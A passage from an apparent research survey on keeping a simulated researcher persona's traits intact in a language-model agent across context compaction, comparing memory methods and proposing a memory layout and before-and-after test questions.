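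Reversible forgetting also uses signposts. In *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026), an agent could replace old tool results with its own notes and restore the originals on request. In one debugging case, it replaced 2.2 million characters with fewer than 10,000 characters of notes. Its estimated cost was at least 67% lower than for an agent that kept everything, but it took 17% longer. A second case showed no saving. The method leaves everything the agent and its users said in place, which makes it unusually safe for a simulated person. But the agent in the debugging case never restored an original, so we can't tell from that case whether an agent recognizes when its notes are inadequate.

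### Structured profiles

The survey experiments showed that a profile divided into labelled parts can predict real people slightly better than their raw answers do. Agents can also consult such a profile as they work. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) stored the identities of two fictional mayoral candidates as networks of short statements, such as "Bob values modernization". Before each action, the agent looked up the statements relevant to its situation.

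The researchers quizzed the candidates on their own identities during a simulated election day and scored how closely their answers resembled the correct ones. By the seventh hour, profile lookups had raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.51 to 0.58 for one candidate and from 0.52 to 0.60 for the other. The agents could consult the profile during the quiz, so part of this gain reflects access to the answers. Giving one of the candidates her whole profile brought her actions closer to her identity than selective lookups did. Each profile had only about 16 statements, so there is little reason to make the agent search it.

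Platnick and colleagues wrote the profiles by hand and never changed them. Their design includes a step that updates a profile after each action, but they did not build it. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) did build a system that revises its profiles, MindMem, which they describe in *We Are What We Remember*. It keeps 40 kinds of information about a fictional character, its user and their relationship, and links every entry to the conversations it came from. A revision keeps the old evidence and records when each statement applies, so a profile can say both that someone generally prefers solitude and that they want company before an interview. This would suit Wednesday's exception to Kessel's doubt, because the exception limits the old belief without cancelling it.

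Jia and colleagues also measured how often a model uses the memories it's given. When given exactly the memories it needed, the model correctly answered 96.7% of direct questions about them. In situations that called for those memories without mentioning them, it used them only 50.7% of the time, and only 20% when the memory was a user's preference. MindMem raised the overall figure to 59.0%, but it includes a second model trained to work out what the user needs, so the gain can't be attributed to the profile alone.

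Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes spreading an identity over six files so that it can survive the loss of one. The files would cover values, memories, procedures, what matters most, relationships, and markers for detecting drift. The procedures file would suit Kessel's habit. Only the first two files exist in Menon's software, and the paper reports no measurements. The drift check would ask the agent a fixed set of questions and raise an alarm if the answers differed too much from a baseline. The alarm would sound whether Kessel had been forgotten or had changed her mind, so a person would have to decide which had happened.

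### Episodes in the person's own words

A profile can state that Kessel reverses conclusions, but an example shows how she does it and when she stops. *MemoryForge* takes this approach by inventing life histories that contain summaries and detailed scenes with the person's words and thoughts. The agent retrieves the memories that suit its situation.

On PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark with 200 personas, two models scored each answer from 1 to 5.

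| Measure | GPT-5.4-mini, flat card | GPT-5.4-mini, life history | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flat card | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.14 | 4.61 | 4.54 | 4.71 |
| Manner of speaking | 2.27 | 4.26 | 4.37 | 4.84 |
| Choice of action | 4.64 | 4.90 | 4.67 | 4.89 |
| Justification of actions | 4.51 | 4.81 | 4.80 | 4.97 |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's gain was in manner of speaking, which Kessel's operators need least. The gains in choosing and justifying actions are more relevant but smaller, partly because the flat cards already scored near the maximum. Removing the detailed scenes lowered these two scores more than removing either kind of summary did.

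These personas are synthetic, so no real person could say whether the agent had got them right. A convincing invented scene counts as a success on this benchmark, but in Kessel's case it would be a fabrication. Results from a second benchmark give a reason to distrust embellishment. Its flat cards came from experts and already contained a lot of information. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents using those cards showed 88% of the specified writing-style attributes, but agents using versions rewritten or expanded by four other methods showed only 72% to 78%. *MemoryForge* did slightly better than the cards, at 91%.

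For Kessel, the episodes should be exact passages from her letters, her interview and her comments during the run. The operators could add passages from the agent's own work after she or a close colleague approved them. If the scaffold chose episodes by similar wording, it could still miss a relevant one, because an argument about deception may share no words with her best example of a reversal. The operators could instead label each episode with its occasion, such as "an argument has just persuaded her".

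### Compacting at better moments, or removing less

Compacting earlier gives each summary less to cover, and in the tests with planted instructions, far more of the instructions survived when the history was short. But it also means more compactions, so the agent would depend sooner on summaries of summaries. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions and did not test which effect is larger over a full session.

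The timing of compaction can also depend on progress in the task. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model periodically check its progress against a short list of conditions. The model compacted its context if it had finished part of the task and continued if it was in the middle of a derivation. This raised accuracy on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus by 5 to 9 points over no compaction, and it cut the cost per question by 30% to 70% across the search tasks. Without the list, some models compacted at unhelpful moments and others hardly ever compacted.

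For Kessel's agent, the list could forbid compaction while she was testing an argument. This would protect a change of mind in progress, but once she reached a verdict, an ordinary summary might still keep the verdict and omit how she tested the argument. The researchers measured only task success, so their results don't show whether the method preserves character.

Selective removal deletes parts of the context instead of summarizing it. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) had an agent label each stretch of its work as exploration or action. A fixed program removed the oldest actions first, since their effects were already saved in files, and never deleted a user's message. One session completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

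The program's order of removal is a poor fit for Kessel. When it trims an exploratory stretch, it deletes the reasoning first, on the grounds that later decisions already reflect the conclusions. But those decisions wouldn't show that she had tried the opposite conclusion. Her operators would want to delete bulky search results first and her reasoning last. Frequent trimming can also be expensive, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and a change near the start of the context forces them to process everything after it again.

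*Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) describes a small program that learns which pieces of history matter to the task and keeps them word for word. With 2,048 tokens of history, agents completed 41.1% of their tasks, compared with 44.0% with the full history. A version for Kessel would instead have to learn which passages help a model answer as she would, and her operators may not have enough examples to train it.

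### Training the person into the weights

If a model were fine-tuned on Kessel's writing, compaction could not remove what it learned. *MemoryForge* gives three reasons to avoid this approach: training a model for each person is expensive, it isn't possible with proprietary models available only through an interface, and it is impractical for personas that change often. To reflect Kessel's Wednesday revision, the model would need more training or a note in the context that contradicted its weights.

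Her dozen papers also have limits as training data. They would teach a model her conclusions and her prose style, but published papers seldom include the arguments an author tried and dropped. Errors in what the model learned would be hard to find because nobody can read weights the way they read a file. No experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model on one person and then followed it through several compactions, so it is only a prediction that this would help preserve her character.

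### A proposed layout for Kessel

The following layout is an untested proposal. It keeps her most important traits visible at all times, gives new views a protected place, and uses search only for details. The token counts are rough allowances.

| Part | Contents | Who can change it | When the agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core file (800 tokens) | Her three traits, with reasons, limits and one exception each | Kessel or her operators | Always, in the system prompt |
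| Record of views (1,500 tokens) | Beliefs, priorities and habits noted during the run, each with a source, date and status | An extractor adds entries, and a person confirms or retires them | After every compaction, beside the summary |
| Episodes (1,200 tokens for two) | Exact passages labelled by occasion | Kessel or her operators | When the agent chooses an experiment or is about to accept an argument |
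| Task summary | Progress, decisions and next steps | The summarizer | After every compaction |
| Complete log | Every readable message and tool result, with headlines | Nobody | When the agent searches it |

The first three parts total 3,500 tokens, or 3.5% of a 100,000-token context. Over 1,000 calls, that is up to 3.5 million extra input tokens, though much of the text would qualify for the lower price. The episodes change most often, so they should go at the end of the context, where replacing them doesn't change the earlier text. The record of views needs to be added back only after a compaction, because the original messages are still in the history until then.

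On Wednesday, the extractor would add an entry like this:

> A small-model finding may carry over if the effect grew steadily across three model sizes. Kessel confirmed this belief on Wednesday, and it limits the first trait in the core file. The source is her message at log line 4,210.

The core file would include a rule that newer entries confirmed by Kessel take precedence over it. Her operators could then revise the file at the next compaction, when most of the context is changing anyway. An entry based only on the agent's reasoning would carry the label "provisional" and expire after two compactions unless someone confirmed it. The expiry rule would limit the damage if the agent lapsed into ordinary opinions, but it would also discard good insights that nobody had time to review.

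The layout depends on people knowing what is unusual about Kessel. If her colleagues had never noticed that she reverses conclusions, the core file and the episode labels would omit the habit, and the extractor might miss it. The log would still contain the evidence, but someone would have to search for it.

### Questions to ask before and after compaction

The operators could test the layout by questioning copies of the agent made just before and just after a compaction, as Ding and colleagues did with coding agents. Kessel should answer the questions before the agent does. The expected answers below follow from her invented traits.

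| Question | Kessel | An ordinary researcher | A caricature of Kessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism found in a small model seems to explain what our largest model does. How far should we rely on it? | Hardly at all, unless the effect grew across several sizes | Moderately, while testing it in the large model | Not at all, because it came from a small model |
| You have four free days and the computers are idle. What will you run? | A particular failed experiment whose cause is still unclear | A promising new experiment | Any failed experiment, even one that failed because a disk was full |
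| The model admits its mistakes when we ask, so it isn't hiding anything. Do you agree? | Considers whether a model that was hiding something would also admit the mistakes we ask about, then compares the two cases | Asks for more evidence | Announces the opposite conclusion and adopts it |
| This effect grew at each of three model sizes. Should we plan around it? | Probably, since her view changed on Wednesday | Probably, but without her reason | No, small-model findings never carry over |

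None of the questions names the trait it tests. The operators should also vary the wording and ask each question several times, since a model's answers differ between attempts. An ordinary researcher might give the same verdict on the last question, so the operators have to assess the explanation too.

The pattern of failures would show what to repair. If the agent answered the third question like an ordinary researcher even before compaction, the habit was never working and the episodes need repair. If it failed only after compaction but could still describe the habit when asked, the information survived but the scaffold didn't supply it at the right moment. An answer from the last column would suggest that the core file needs more exceptions. An outdated answer to the fourth question would suggest that an entry in the record of views is missing or was ignored.
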